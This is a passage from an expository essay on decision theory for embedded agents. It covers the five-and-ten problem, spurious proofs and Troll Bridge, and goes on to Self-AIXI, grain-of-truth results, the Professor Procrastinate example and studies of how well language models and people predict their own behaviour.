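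They then consider an agent that checks short proofs first and acts on the first one that ranks the two bills, whichever way it ranks them. This agent takes the 10, because there is a very short proof that the 10 pays 10 and the 5 pays 5. But that proof gets longer when the environment's code is harder to follow, while the length of the spurious proof hardly changes. In a complicated world, the agent may therefore find the spurious proof first, a concern that *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* also raises.

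Ian Televan raised a different doubt in the comments on *Decision Theory*, a 2018 forum version of the same material. He argued that the program isn't malfunctioning when it takes the 5, because it was never written to find the best action. Demski replied that someone had once seriously proposed a similar program, and that anyone unaware of spurious proofs might write one by accident.

A better program collects every payoff it can prove and takes the action with the highest one. In the five-and-ten problem, it takes the 10. A spuriously low claim about the 10 does no harm, because the program also has the proof that the 10 pays 10. If it could prove a spuriously high claim about the 5, it would take the 5, which would make the claim's "if" true. The 5 would then have to pay that amount if the program's logic is sound, but it pays only 5, so there can be no such proof. This program still fails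 on a harder problem, Troll Bridge.

### Uncertainty about one's own act

People often reply that an agent can never be certain what it will do, since its hardware might fail. P(A) is then small but not zero, and P(Y | A) has a definite value.

That value can still be absurd. To put numbers on an example from *Embedded Agency*, suppose a path to the left is worth 5 and a path to the right is worth 10. The agent would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and the damage would lower its payoff by 100. Given that it goes right, its expected payoff is 10 − 100 = −90, so it goes left, even though an undamaged agent would get 10 by going right. Going right is a sign of damage, just as extra care was a sign of severe illness in the intensive-care unit's records, and it remains one because the agent never goes right when undamaged.

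Being unsure what situation it is in doesn't help the agent much either. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the usual mistake when it reasons about that case.

Gurkenglas, a commenter on *Decision Theory*, suggested a more careful version. The agent gives each bill a nonzero probability, though one may be ε, a quantity smaller than any ordinary positive number. Suppose the agent proves that the 5 pays 5 and the 10 pays 0. It will take the 10 with probability ε and expect 5 − 5ε, but it will actually get 5 + 5ε on average, because the 10 really pays 10. A proof of the claim would no longer make the claim true, so the agent can't use Löb's theorem to prove it.

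Garrabrant answered that the agent really does take the 10 occasionally, so this is more than uncertainty. He also thought the approach relied on a clean boundary between the agent and everything else. Suppose the agent has a twin with the same code, and both get nothing if they choose differently. The agent ignores proofs about its own choice, but it might still prove by Löb's theorem that its twin takes the 5, which would make taking the 10 look worthless. Gurkenglas replied that the twin's choice would include the same tiny chance, so nobody could prove what the twin would do. They didn't reach agreement, but Garrabrant accepted that a source of true randomness with no other effect on the world would let an agent work out what its actions cause.

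### Random exploration

An agent that faces the same problem many times could sometimes act at random and learn from the results. A few random tries would show that taking the 10 yields 10.

This works only if the agent can't tell when it is about to explore. If it could, it might treat the exploratory rounds as a separate kind of case and apply nothing it learned from them to the ordinary rounds. One way to prevent this is to make the agent take a different action whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do next.

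Even then, the outcome of a rare exploratory act may not show what would happen if the agent acted that way regularly. The would-be security guard who learns from random thefts that stealing is profitable has learned nothing about how an interviewer would treat a habitual thief.

Exploration can also be disastrous. Demski (2021) notes in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that an agent that must keep exploring will eventually press a button that destroys the world, if that is one of its options. Garrabrant had considered an agent that almost never explores in reality and learns from simulated worlds in which its random numbers came out differently. But people in the real world might reward or punish the agent for what it does in the simulations, in which case it can't simply compare the simulated results.

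### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov proposed a remedy for agents that search for proofs. Before considering any payoffs, the agent checks whether it can prove that it will not take some action. If it finds such a proof, it takes that action immediately. Researchers call this "playing chicken with the universe".

If the agent's logic is sound, it never finds such a proof, because finding one would make the proved statement false. So it can't deduce its own decision, and it can't use a proof that it won't take the 10 to show that the 10 would pay 0.

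A forum contributor has objected that the agent might instead prove something closely linked to its choice. Suppose the agent always pictures the number on a bill just before taking it, and proves from a scan of its own brain that it will picture a 5. It also knows that if it took the 10, it would picture only a 10. Assuming that it takes the 10 then leads to a contradiction, from which any payoff follows, even though the agent has never explicitly proved that it won't take the 10.

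This objection doesn't work against an agent that draws every conclusion its proofs allow. Such an agent would combine the two facts, conclude that it won't take the 10, and take the 10 under the rule. But every real program has a limited search, so the objection does work against real programs, which may come across the false payoff before they reach the conclusion that triggers the rule.

### Intervening on a logical fact

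The agent with the two paths would choose correctly if it used P(Y | do(A)), because setting its own action wouldn't damage its circuits. But when the agent's code is known, its decision is a mathematical fact, the output of a particular program. Supposing that the program has a different output is like supposing that 7 isn't prime. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, call such suppositions "counterpossibles" and discuss two ways to base a decision theory on them, one using graphical models and the other proof search.

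This is easy in the five-and-ten problem. The agent replaces its own output with "10", leaves the environment's code alone, and finds that it gets 10. A comment on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* attributes the whole problem to using a logical "if" where a counterfactual "if" was needed. Demski agrees that the problem disappears if the agent reasons only about its environment and ignores what it knows about its own code.

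Deciding what else should change along with the output is harder. If the agent's program had a different output, an exact copy would too. It is less clear what would happen to a program that reaches its decision by slightly different steps, or to a predictor that is right nine times out of ten. *Embedded Agency* mentions the idea that an agent's "logical control" over other programs falls as they become less like it, but gives no rule for how fast. Experiments can show what a drug causes, but not what would be true if a program's output were different from what it is.

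A later forum proposal is meant to avoid this problem. In its example, a professor is deciding whether to slash his own car's tyres. If he assumes that he has slashed them, he will conclude that he must have had an excellent reason, because he is sensible. He should instead imagine someone exactly like himself who slashes the tyres, and ask what happens to that person. Similarly, the agent imagines a copy of itself with one choice fixed in advance and works out what the copy would receive. A copy that always takes the 10 receives 10, and the agent cannot use Löb's theorem to prove otherwise.

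One reply was that this is essentially Pearl's do() operator, so it may fail where other agents predict or copy the agent. The proposer concedes one such case, in which two players in a prisoner's dilemma can read each other's code, and the second cooperates only if doing so gets the first to cooperate. A copy of the first player with a fixed choice never meets this condition, because its choice doesn't depend on what the second does. The first player therefore calculates that the second will always defect, and defects too. The proposer answers that players shouldn't distinguish between someone who has committed to a choice and someone who is still making it. That would solve the problem if everyone complied, but the agent can't make the others comply.

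### Probabilities for unproved statements

The remedies so far mostly concern agents that either prove a statement or know nothing about it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that gives every statement in a formal language a probability and improves these probabilities over time. These include statements about the results of long computations and about the algorithm's own probabilities.

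The algorithm sets probabilities like prices in a market where simple trading programs bet on mathematical statements. The prices must not let any efficient trading program make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. An agent that uses the algorithm doesn't have to know every logical consequence of its own code, so it can be 60% sure of its next action without contradicting itself.

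*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) says that using these probabilities to calculate expected utilities fails because of the difficulty of making counterfactual claims, which Garrabrant had pointed out in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017). A bet on what happens "if the agent takes the 10" is called off if the agent takes the 5. A trader who wrongly bets that the 10 pays nothing may therefore deter the agent from taking it and never lose money. Random exploration would expose the trader's error, but Oesterheld and his co-authors don't think a theory of rationality should require agents to act at random.

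### Testing promises

One theory avoids assigning values to untaken actions. The agent faces a long series of decisions with rewards between 0 and 1. Each time, it makes a choice and estimates the reward. It also has a list of hypotheses, each of which gives a recommended choice and a promised reward for making it.

Oesterheld and colleagues call the agent rational if it meets two conditions. The first is that it doesn't overestimate its rewards on average in the long run. If eₜ is its estimate in round t and rₜ is the reward, the average of eₜ − rₜ must not stay above zero.

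The second condition applies when a hypothesis keeps predicting higher rewards than the agent itself estimates. The agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if it has tested it by taking the recommended actions, and the rewards have fallen short of the predictions by a total that keeps growing.

In the five-and-ten problem, suppose taking the $10 gives a reward of 1 and taking the $5 gives 0.5. The hypothesis "take the $10 and get 1" is right whenever the agent tests it, so the agent can reject it only a finite number of times. After that, the agent must estimate its reward as 1. Since it must not overestimate, its average reward must approach 1, which means it takes the $10 nearly every time. The spurious claim that the $10 gives 0 doesn't prevent this, because a hypothesis predicts the reward only for the action it recommends, and the agent doesn't have to disprove a prediction of 0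 before following a hypothesis that predicts more.

The proof that such agents can exist uses an auction. Before each decision, the hypotheses bid for the right to make it, and none can bid more than it owns. The winner pays its bid and collects the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance that shrinks over time, but its total grows without limit, so even a hypothesis that has lost everything will eventually get another chance.

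They also use a problem that no agent can solve by knowing the value of each option and choosing the better one. The first option is worth 0.5. The second is worth 1 if the agent's program would choose the first, and 0 otherwise. Whichever option the agent knows it will take, the other is worth more. This resembles the intensive-care unit's cut-off, where every forecast led to a response that made the forecast wrong.

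In the auction, the hypothesis "take the second option and get 1" loses its whole bid every time it wins. Suppose it has lost everything by round 1,000 and its allowance in round n is 1/n. It then needs until about round 1,650 to save the 0.5 it must exceed to win again, and the next wait is longer. The agent learns to take the certain 0.5 in all but a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero. The theory defines rewards only for actions the agent takes, so the calculation never includes the 1 it could supposedly have had from the second option.

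The same reasoning leads these agents to take one box in Newcomb's problem, since taking one box pays well whenever they try it. Causal theorists will object, as before, that each agent could have had another $1,000 by taking both boxes.

The theory guarantees good results only in the long run, so it is of little use to an agent facing a single important decision. It accounts for the reward from the current decision but not for the effects on later ones. The agent must also test any hypothesis that keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent expects, even if the test involves pressing a button that destroys the world. And an agent that covers every hypothesis computable within some time limit generally needs more time than that limit to run.

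### Troll Bridge

*Troll Bridge*, a forum post by Demski, presents a problem that several of these remedies fail to solve. Demski credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent gains 10 if it crosses a bridge safely and 0 if it stays on its own side. If the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", a troll will blow up the bridge and the agent loses 10.

In the first version, the dumb reason is faulty logic. The agent reasons with Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove. The troll blows up the bridge only if these axioms are inconsistent. Nearly all mathematicians believe that they are consistent, but by Löb's theorem the agent can't prove it. The agent can, however, reason like this:

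1. Suppose I can prove that crossing costs me 10, and I cross anyway.
2. I cross only if I have proved that crossing pays something better.
3. I have then proved two incompatible things about an action I really take, so my logic is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing does cost me 10.

So a proof that crossing leads to a loss of 10 would make that claim true. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove the claim outright, so it doesn't cross.

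One commenter found this entirely reasonable. An agent that crosses only when it can prove that crossing is safe would have to prove its own consistency, which only an inconsistent agent can do. Demski accepts that such an agent cannot cross, but he is troubled that it is certain the bridge would blow up if it crossed, when it should be unsure.

His second version makes this harder to defend. The agent now uses probabilities and maximizes expected utility, with a chicken rule that makes it cross if it gives crossing a probability of zero. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of that rule. An agent that thinks an explosion is unlikely should take the risk. But the same argument still makes the agent certain that the bridge would blow up if it crossed. It would refuse to cross even if the explosion reduced its utility by only 0.000001.

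Exploration doesn't help the agent if the troll also counts a random crossing as dumb. Demski sees exploration as related to the chicken rule. Under the original rule, the agent takes an action if it has proved that it won't. Under a looser rule, it takes any action whose probability is below some small ε, and under exploration, it takes every action with probability ε. He reports that an exploring agent based on logical induction may cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops crossing. The post doesn't give the derivation for this case.

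Agents that search for proofs need something like the chicken rule to block spurious proofs, but the troll exploits that rule. A related idea was to trust "if A, then Y" when its proof is much shorter than any proof that A is false. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* argues against this idea with a similarly structured problem, in which one action pays 10 if arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and the other always pays 5.

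Agents that don't reason about themselves fare better. If the troll blows up the bridge only when arithmetic is inconsistent, and arithmetic is consistent, every crossing succeeds. Oesterheld and colleagues' theorem about guaranteed payoffs then implies that their agent learns to cross. If the troll also blows up the bridge on trial crossings, the agent will learn to stay away, which is reasonable because every attempt to cross fails.

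Commenters debated whether an agent may treat its own action as a sign that it has gone wrong. Demski gives the example of a chess player who sees that offering her queen would force checkmate in four moves. She reasons that only poor players put their queen in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the next three moves, so she decides against it. Demski later conceded that it can be sensible to expect more mistakes after a move that looks bad. He still thought it was wrong to do so if the move looks bad only because of the mistakes the player expects to follow it.

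Another commenter said that the agent's forecast would be right for an onlooker. Someone who knows the code and sees the agent step onto the bridge should expect an explosion. But the agent needs to forecast what crossing would cause, so it should ignore what crossing would reveal about its reasoning. This seems right, though it again requires an account of which logical facts to hold fixed.

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski argues that if an agent's forecasts of what its actions would bring about differ from its conditional expectations, it will accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss. The two should therefore agree in real situations. But the agent needn't calculate one from the other, so they can differ inside a hypothetical argument. Suppose the agent independently expects 10 from crossing the bridge. Even if it had a proof that crossing yields −10, it would cross,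 and the bridge would stand. Because a proof of that claim would not make it true, Löb's theorem no longer gives the proof, and both kinds of forecast can be 10.

Demski says he hasn't yet constructed a theory that works like this. A commenter asked where the independent forecast of 10 would come from, and thought it unreasonable to simply give the agent a belief it can never revise, even if the belief does no harm in this case. Demski also considers letting the agent respect logic a little less strictly, which can block the troll's argument by luck. He finds this unprincipled, because making the agent more logical would then improve its beliefs but worsen its decisions.

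### Whether real agents face the problem

Another commenter on the forum version of *Embedded Agency* doubted that an embedded agent could know its own code perfectly, or even be certain that it is a computer. Without that certainty, an agent would have a reason to keep looking for a better answer than $5. No hospital or central bank could prove theorems about its own next decision. Demski says problems like Troll Bridge aren't high on his list of concerns.

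*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives a version of Löb's theorem for bounded agents, so a program can still have this problem even if its proof search has to stop.

Demski and Garrabrant mainly answer that they never meant to predict that intelligent machines would get stuck this way. The five-and-ten problem has no practical difficulties, yet researchers still can't define in general what an untaken action would lead to. People manage without a theory. Someone who knows she will take the $10 may imagine that she would take the $5 only if, say, she had gone blind, but she still sees that she would end up with less money.

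The error can also arise without any proofs. An agent that wrongly thinks an action is bad will avoid it and so never see the evidence that would correct the mistake. This happened to the hospital system that learned from records that left out severity. Once it stopped treating patients, no new results could show that treatment helped.

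## Predicting one's own later actions

An action's results often depend on what the agent does next. To forecast those results, the agent then has to predict its own later choices, which is different from predicting a choice while making it.

The philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter gave the standard example in *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986). An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. Procrastinate is the best person for the job and could easily write the review, but he tends to put things off. Suppose accepting and writing the review is worth 10, accepting and not writing it is worth −10, and declining, which lets the editor ask someone else, is worth 0.

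If p is the chance that he writes the review once he has accepted, accepting is worth

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

At a 30% chance of writing, this is −4. Accepting is better than declining only if the chance is above 50%.

### What one will do and what one could do

Actualists say the professor should decline to write the review, because they evaluate an action by what would actually follow it, including the agent's own later failures. Possibilists say he should accept, because nothing would prevent him from writing the review and accepting is the first step in the best course of action open to him.

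The main argument for actualism is that following the possibilist's advice will probably lead to the worst result. The main objection is that actualism makes unreliability an excuse, since the professor has to take on fewer reviews the worse his record is.

As actualists, Jackson and Pargetter held that he ought not to accept, but they also held that he ought to accept and write. This sounds contradictory, since he can't accept and write without accepting. They replied that the two judgments compare different options. Accepting and writing is better than any other complete course of action, while accepting, given what he would do afterwards, is worse than declining.

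The forecasts behind these judgments are consistent. Accepting and writing is worth 10, and accepting is worth −4. The professor can choose to accept and write if he can form an intention now that he will still act on next month. Douglas Portmore and some other philosophers therefore count a course of action as an option only if the agent's present intentions would ensure that it is carried out.

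The professor may also be able to change p. Suppose he can promise the editor weekly drafts, which raises his chance of finishing to 80% but adds an inconvenience of 1. Accepting with the promise is then worth 20 × 0.8 − 10 − 1 = 5. He would miss this option if he assumed that he would write the review, because the promise would then seem pointless. He also needs the forecast of 10, since it shows that a way of making himself fully reliable would be worth any inconvenience below 10.

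### When self-prediction evades responsibility

Berislav Marušić, in *Evidence and Agency* (2015), considers people who promise or resolve to do something difficult, such as giving up smoking, despite evidence that they may well fail. He argues that if success is up to them, they can rationally believe they will succeed, and that they should settle whether they will do it by deciding, based on their reasons for doing it. On this view, a professor who says "I probably won't write it" is predicting his own action as a colleague would, instead of deciding what to do.

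Stephen White defends a larger role for such predictions in *Self-Prediction in Practical Reasoning*. He argues that imperfect people are responsible for managing themselves, and that they can't do so if they ignore the ways they are likely to go wrong. He accepts that the charge of evasion has some truth, but denies that using a self-prediction is always evasive.

The cases differ partly in when the professor makes his choice. When he answers the editor, he can't yet do next month's work, and a 30% forecast that he will write the review can protect the editor from being left without one. Once he has accepted and is sitting at his desk, writing is worth 10 and not writing is worth −10. If he then cites the 30% as a reason to go to the cinema, he is treating his own present choice as someone else's.

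Marušić's view is most convincing when believing in success helps to bring it about, and less convincing when someone else will suffer the consequences of failure. The editor can't decide what the professor will do, so she needs the 30% estimate, and he would mislead her if he told her only what he was resolved to do.

### Replacing planning with a self-model

The same choice arises in designing artificial agents. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in and gives simpler ones more weight. It searches through all its possible future actions and the observations that might follow, and assumes that it will take the best action it could at every later step. This assumption is accurate for AIXI because it will make the same kind of calculation at each of those steps.

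With two actions and two possible observations per step, the search covers 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible histories after only ten steps. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues describe an alternative called Self-AIXI, which predicts its later actions instead of planning them.

Self-AIXI has a set of hypotheses about its environment and another about its own policy, the rule by which it acts. If h is the history so far, the self-model's probability that the agent will take action a is

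ζ(a | h) = Σ ω(π | h) π(a | h)

Here π is a possible policy and ω(π | h) is the probability that the agent is following it. The agent updates these probabilities whenever it sees itself act. It combines its hypotheses about the environment into a mixture ξ in the same way.

For each available action a, the agent then calculates Q(h, a), the total discounted reward it expects if it takes a now and afterwards behaves as ζ predicts. It takes the action with the highest Q. It chooses only its present action and forecasts the rest of its behaviour, much as an actualist would.

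Suppose such an agent faces the professor's problem repeatedly and thinks it is either reliable, writing 90% of the reviews it accepts, or unreliable, writing 10%. It thinks it is 25% likely to be reliable, so its chance of writing a review it accepts is 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 10% = 30%, and accepting is worth −4. If it accepted one review and wrote it, the probability that it is reliable would rise to 0.225/0.3 = 75%. It would then forecast a 70% chance of writing the next review if it accepted, and accepting would be worth 4.

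### What the proof assumes

Catt and colleagues prove that the expected gap between Self-AIXI's value and AIXI's shrinks to zero as the agent gains experience. They measure both values by the agent's own mixture of environments.

The action with the highest Q is at least as good as the one the self-model predicted. The self-model then learns to predict the agent's improved behaviour, which makes the next estimates of Q more accurate. Once the self-model predicts the agent correctly, changing any single action would not improve on the predicted behaviour. Under the theorem's conditions, the agent's behaviour is then close to the best possible.

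The proof assumes that the agent's actual policy is among the policies it considers. It also assumes that the agent is "sensible off-policy", which roughly means that its shortfall is not much larger after actions it doesn't normally take than after those it does. Catt and colleagues conjecture that this is true except in exotic cases.

The repeated professor's problem shows why the second assumption matters. The agent declines because its 30% forecast that it would write gives accepting an expected value of −4. This forecast is much too low, since if the agent ever accepted, it would choose writing, worth 10, over not writing, worth −10. But it doesn't learn this by declining, so it can keep declining forever. The hospital system that stopped treating patients similarly never saw that treatment worked, but here the agent is mistaken about itself.

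Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, call the assumptions in the original proof unjustified and propose a fix. Their version of Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest Q-value with probability 1 − τ and otherwise picks one at random. They prove that its value eventually stays within some small amount ε of the best possible, without assuming that the agent is sensible off-policy.

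If τ is 10%, the agent in the professor's problem accepts 5% of the invitations it would rather decline. After accepting, it writes the review 95% of the time. Once its self-model reflects this, the value of accepting rises to 20 × 0.95 − 10 = 9, and the agent starts accepting on purpose. It still declines 5% of invitations by accident, so continued exploration lowers its average from 10 to 0.95 × 9 = 8.55.

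Catt and colleagues also compared practical approximations of Self-AIXI and AIXI in five small environments. The Self-AIXI approximation did better in three and equally well in the other two. The results are encouraging for self-prediction as a way to save computation, but the approximations don't have the theoretical agents' guarantees.

Kim and Lee describe an agent called AIQI that predicts the total reward that will follow each action, without modeling its environment or its individual later actions. It takes the action with the highest prediction, again with some random exploration. They prove that it too ends up within ε of the best possible value.

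However, AIQI has to learn from its own behaviour. If its record comes from another agent, it may learn what each action is worth when that agent makes the later choices. A diligent newcomer who studied only Professor Procrastinate's record would conclude that accepting reviews is unwise. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can remain far from the best policy in such cases, even when another policy would learn to behave optimally.

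### The grain of truth

A Bayesian agent can't learn a hypothesis to which it assigns zero probability. For example, if the professor's agent doesn't explore, it will always write after accepting, but it considers only policies under which it writes 90% or 10% of the time. It will therefore shift towards the 90% hypothesis but never learn that it always writes.

Economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied this condition in 1993 for players who learn about each other during a repeated game. A player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth" if they give positive probability to the strategies the other players are actually using. The player's forecasts then converge to the true probabilities of what will happen.

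The agent's initial probability for the true hypothesis can be small. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard bound on the total error. If this initial probability is w, the agent's expected cumulative error, measured by how far its probabilities diverge from the true ones, is at most −log w. For w = 1/1024, that is 10 bits over the agent's entire future. The agent can't go on making large errors, though the bound doesn't limit when it makes them.

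An agent that models itself has trouble meeting the condition because its policy depends on its beliefs. If its policy isn't on its list of hypotheses, its designer can add it. But this changes the self-model, which may lead the agent to a new policy that isn't on the list either. Two agents that model each other have the same problem, because adding one agent's policy to the other's list can change what the other does. The designer needs a fixed point, a set of hypotheses that contains the policies of agents that use that set.

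In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues construct such a set using a reflective oracle, a theoretical device that Benja Fallenstein and others introduced in 2015. A program can query the oracle about whether a given program's probability of producing a certain output is above a chosen number, even if the given program also queries the same oracle.

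A contrary program cannot defeat the oracle by asking whether it is more than 50% likely to output 1 and then doing the opposite. A definite answer would be wrong, but the oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly at the threshold. If the oracle says yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, so the probability is exactly 50% and the oracle has made no mistake. The intensive-care unit got a correct forecast in a similar way, by randomizing its care at exactly 70%.

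Wyeth and colleagues use this device to define a class of policies that includes every computable policy and the best responses of agents whose beliefs range over the class. Earlier results had shown that no class could meet a certain set of reasonable-looking conditions. The new class is consistent with those results because it violates one of the conditions, which requires every randomized policy to have a deterministic counterpart that always takes actions the randomized policy is fairly likely to take.

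Jan Leike and others published an earlier solution in 2016. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike, say the 2016 work did not fully state or prove the solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem.

Wyeth and colleagues then apply the construction to Self-AIXI. Catt and colleagues had assumed that the agent's policy was in the class it considered, but had left finding a suitable class to future work. Wyeth and colleagues prove that the policies computable with a reflective oracle form a suitable class. They don't show that the agent is sensible off-policy, and say nobody has shown this for any combination of policies and environments. Kim and Lee's exploring agent avoids this problem but still needs the grain-of-truth assumption.

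Some reflective oracles are "limit-computable", which means that a program can produce a series of approximations that converge to the right answer, but cannot determine when it is close. A real computer could therefore approximate such an oracle, but an agent with a deadline would have to act on an approximation of unknown quality.

The proofs about several players also assume that all the players use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for people in general. The assumption is more natural for a single agent, which can use one oracle to model both itself and its surroundings.

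They also correct a formula in the original paper that left out what the agent's latest action reveals about its policy. Suppose the professor's agent thinks that a reliable agent accepts 60% of invitations and an unreliable one 20%. Treating its acceptance as evidence would then raise the probability that it is reliable from 25% to 50%, its chance of writing from 30% to 50%, and the value of accepting from −4 to 0. Evidential and causal decision theorists have long disagreed about whether an agent should choose an action partly for what it reveals. The corrected Self-AIXI follows evidential decision theory with respect to its own later behaviour.

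### Predicting oneself and the world together

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment, so its actions can change its view of its own policy but not its view of other agents. Meulemans and colleagues remove this separation by giving their agent hypotheses about whole "universes", each of which assigns probabilities to both the agent's actions and its observations.

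If λ is a possible universe, the agent updates on its own action a by

w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

where w(λ | h) is the probability of λ before the action and ρ(a | h) is the average probability of the action over all the universes considered. It updates on observations in the same way. An action that was likelier in some universes than in others is therefore evidence about which universe the agent is in, including what other agents there will do.

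Meulemans and colleagues illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of an AI system. Each copy gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. The copies can't affect each other's choices.

To add numbers, suppose the agent isn't sure how similar the other player is, and starts with these probabilities:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
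| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent cooperates | 45% | 5% |
| Agent defects | 5% | 45% |

If the agent supposes that it cooperates, the chance that the other cooperates is 45/50 = 90%, so cooperating is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. If it supposes that it defects, the chance is 10%, so defecting is worth 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2. The agent therefore cooperates. An agent with separate beliefs would put the chance at 50% whatever it did. Cooperating would then be worth 1 and defecting 2, so it would defect.

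Meulemans and colleagues measure the link between the agent and its surroundings by mutual information, which is how much you learn about one by knowing the other. The mutual information is about 0.53 bits in the table and zero with separate beliefs. They prove that an agent with no link in its initial beliefs behaves exactly like one that models itself and its environment separately.

On one view, agents should normally expect some link between themselves and other agents. Several AI systems may come from the same base model, and organisms may share genes. Systems that developed separately may also have found the same solution to a problem. A universe takes less information to describe if its agents are similar, so an agent that gives more weight to simpler universes will expect such a link from the start.

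A causal theorist will object that the other copy's choice doesn't depend on this copy's. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential approach partly because it makes this kind of cooperation possible, and partly because current AI models estimate ordinary conditional probabilities and don't easily allow for interventions. The second reason is about convenience, and the evidential approach also leaves the agent open to the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described, in which a model treats its own guess as an expert's informed choice.

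### What depends on the grain of truth in the joint framework

An agent can update on its own actions, and therefore cooperate with a copy of itself, even if its prior lacks a grain of truth. It only needs beliefs that link its own actions to the other player's. If those beliefs are wrong, it might cooperate with a player that has nothing in common with it.

The agent's forecasts converge to the true probabilities because of the grain of truth. Since the true universe includes the agent, it learns to correctly predict its own behaviour as well as that of other agents, which may also be predicting it. Meulemans and colleagues construct a class of universes that satisfies the grain-of-truth condition, partly by extending reflective oracles. They prove that a "reflective universal inductor", which can make predictions about programs that use the inductor itself, would also work.

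The agents' behaviour in repeated games then converges towards what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. The agents can still be wrong about actions they don't take, and a mistake of this kind kept the professor's agent declining. A stronger equilibrium, in which the agents also agree on how their choices are connected, requires further conditions.

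One version of the agent plans over the entire future and ignores its self-model's predictions of its own actions, though it still updates on the actions it takes. Another plans only k steps ahead and uses the self-model for everything after that. As this agent acts, its self-model learns to predict an agent that plans k steps ahead. Planning k steps ahead and then relying on that prediction has roughly the effect of planning 2k steps ahead, and the process can repeat. Under further assumptions, the agent's behaviour approaches that of an agent that plans without limit.

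### Language models predicting themselves

Self-AIXI's self-model learns only from the agent's past actions, so an onlooker with the same record and the same initial beliefs would make the same forecasts. Researchers have tested whether language models can predict their own behavior better than such an onlooker could.

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues asked models how they would respond to a prompt, without letting them respond first. For example, a model might be asked for the second character of the answer it would produce. The researchers trained one model to predict its own behaviour and trained a second model to predict the first model's behaviour from the same facts. They then compared how the two models predicted the first model's behaviour on new tasks. The models tested included GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama-3, which much stronger systems have since replaced.

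A model usually predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on that behaviour did. Llama-3 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o after training on Llama's behaviour. GPT-4o was the more capable model, so greater general ability doesn't explain the result. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour with further training, its predictions about itself moved towards the new behaviour.

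These predictions concerned simple properties of short answers. The researchers didn't succeed with more complex tasks or ones very different from those in training. A model that can predict one character of its next answer may be unable to predict whether it will finish a long project.

Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, used a stricter comparison. They asked 21 open models about grammar and word prediction and checked the answers against the probabilities the models assigned to the text. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than a very similar model's answers would have. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves and Song and colleagues did not. But Song and colleagues' result suggests that a model's advantage over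 a very different model in predicting itself may partly reflect how different the two models are.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) studied a problem closer to the professor's in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* They asked models to predict their own success at tasks, including tasks with many steps, and to decide whether to take on work when failure carried a penalty. All the models were overconfident, though most predicted better than chance which tasks they would complete. Several became more overconfident as they worked through the tasks with many steps. The models' decisions were roughly rational given the probabilities they reported, so their poor choices came mainly from inaccurate forecasts.

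In the professor's problem, an agent that thinks it is 70% likely to write the review when the true chance is 30% will accept, expecting an average payoff of 4 but getting −4. Unlike the agent that wrongly declines, it will see its failures and can learn from them. Some of the models that Barkan and colleagues tested became less overconfident after failing, but others did not.

### People predicting themselves

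Predicting one's own behavior can also change it. Steven Sherman showed this in *On the Self-Erasing Nature of Errors of Prediction* (1980). In one study, he asked people to predict whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for a cancer charity. About 48% predicted they would. When the charity called a few days later, 31% of those who had made a prediction agreed, compared with 4% of people who hadn't been asked to make one.

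The predictions were far too optimistic compared with the 4%, but making them brought people's behaviour much closer to what they had predicted. Sherman therefore called the errors self-erasing. In another study, people predicted that they would be less willing to write an essay against their own opinions than others turned out to be, and they were less willing after making that prediction.

Later studies found much smaller effects on average. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2016) combined 116 published tests in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. A 2015 meta-analysis by Rodrigues and colleagues, limited to randomized trials on health behaviour, found an effect of 0.09 and signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished.

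By a standard conversion, an effect of 0.24 would raise the professor's chance of writing from 30% to about 40%, and an effect of 0.09 would raise it to about 34%. Accepting would be worth about −2 in the first case and −3.3 in the second, still less than declining. Asking himself whether he will write the review might help a little, but he would still need something like the weekly drafts before he should accept.

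## Scoring and checking forecasts the agent has acted on

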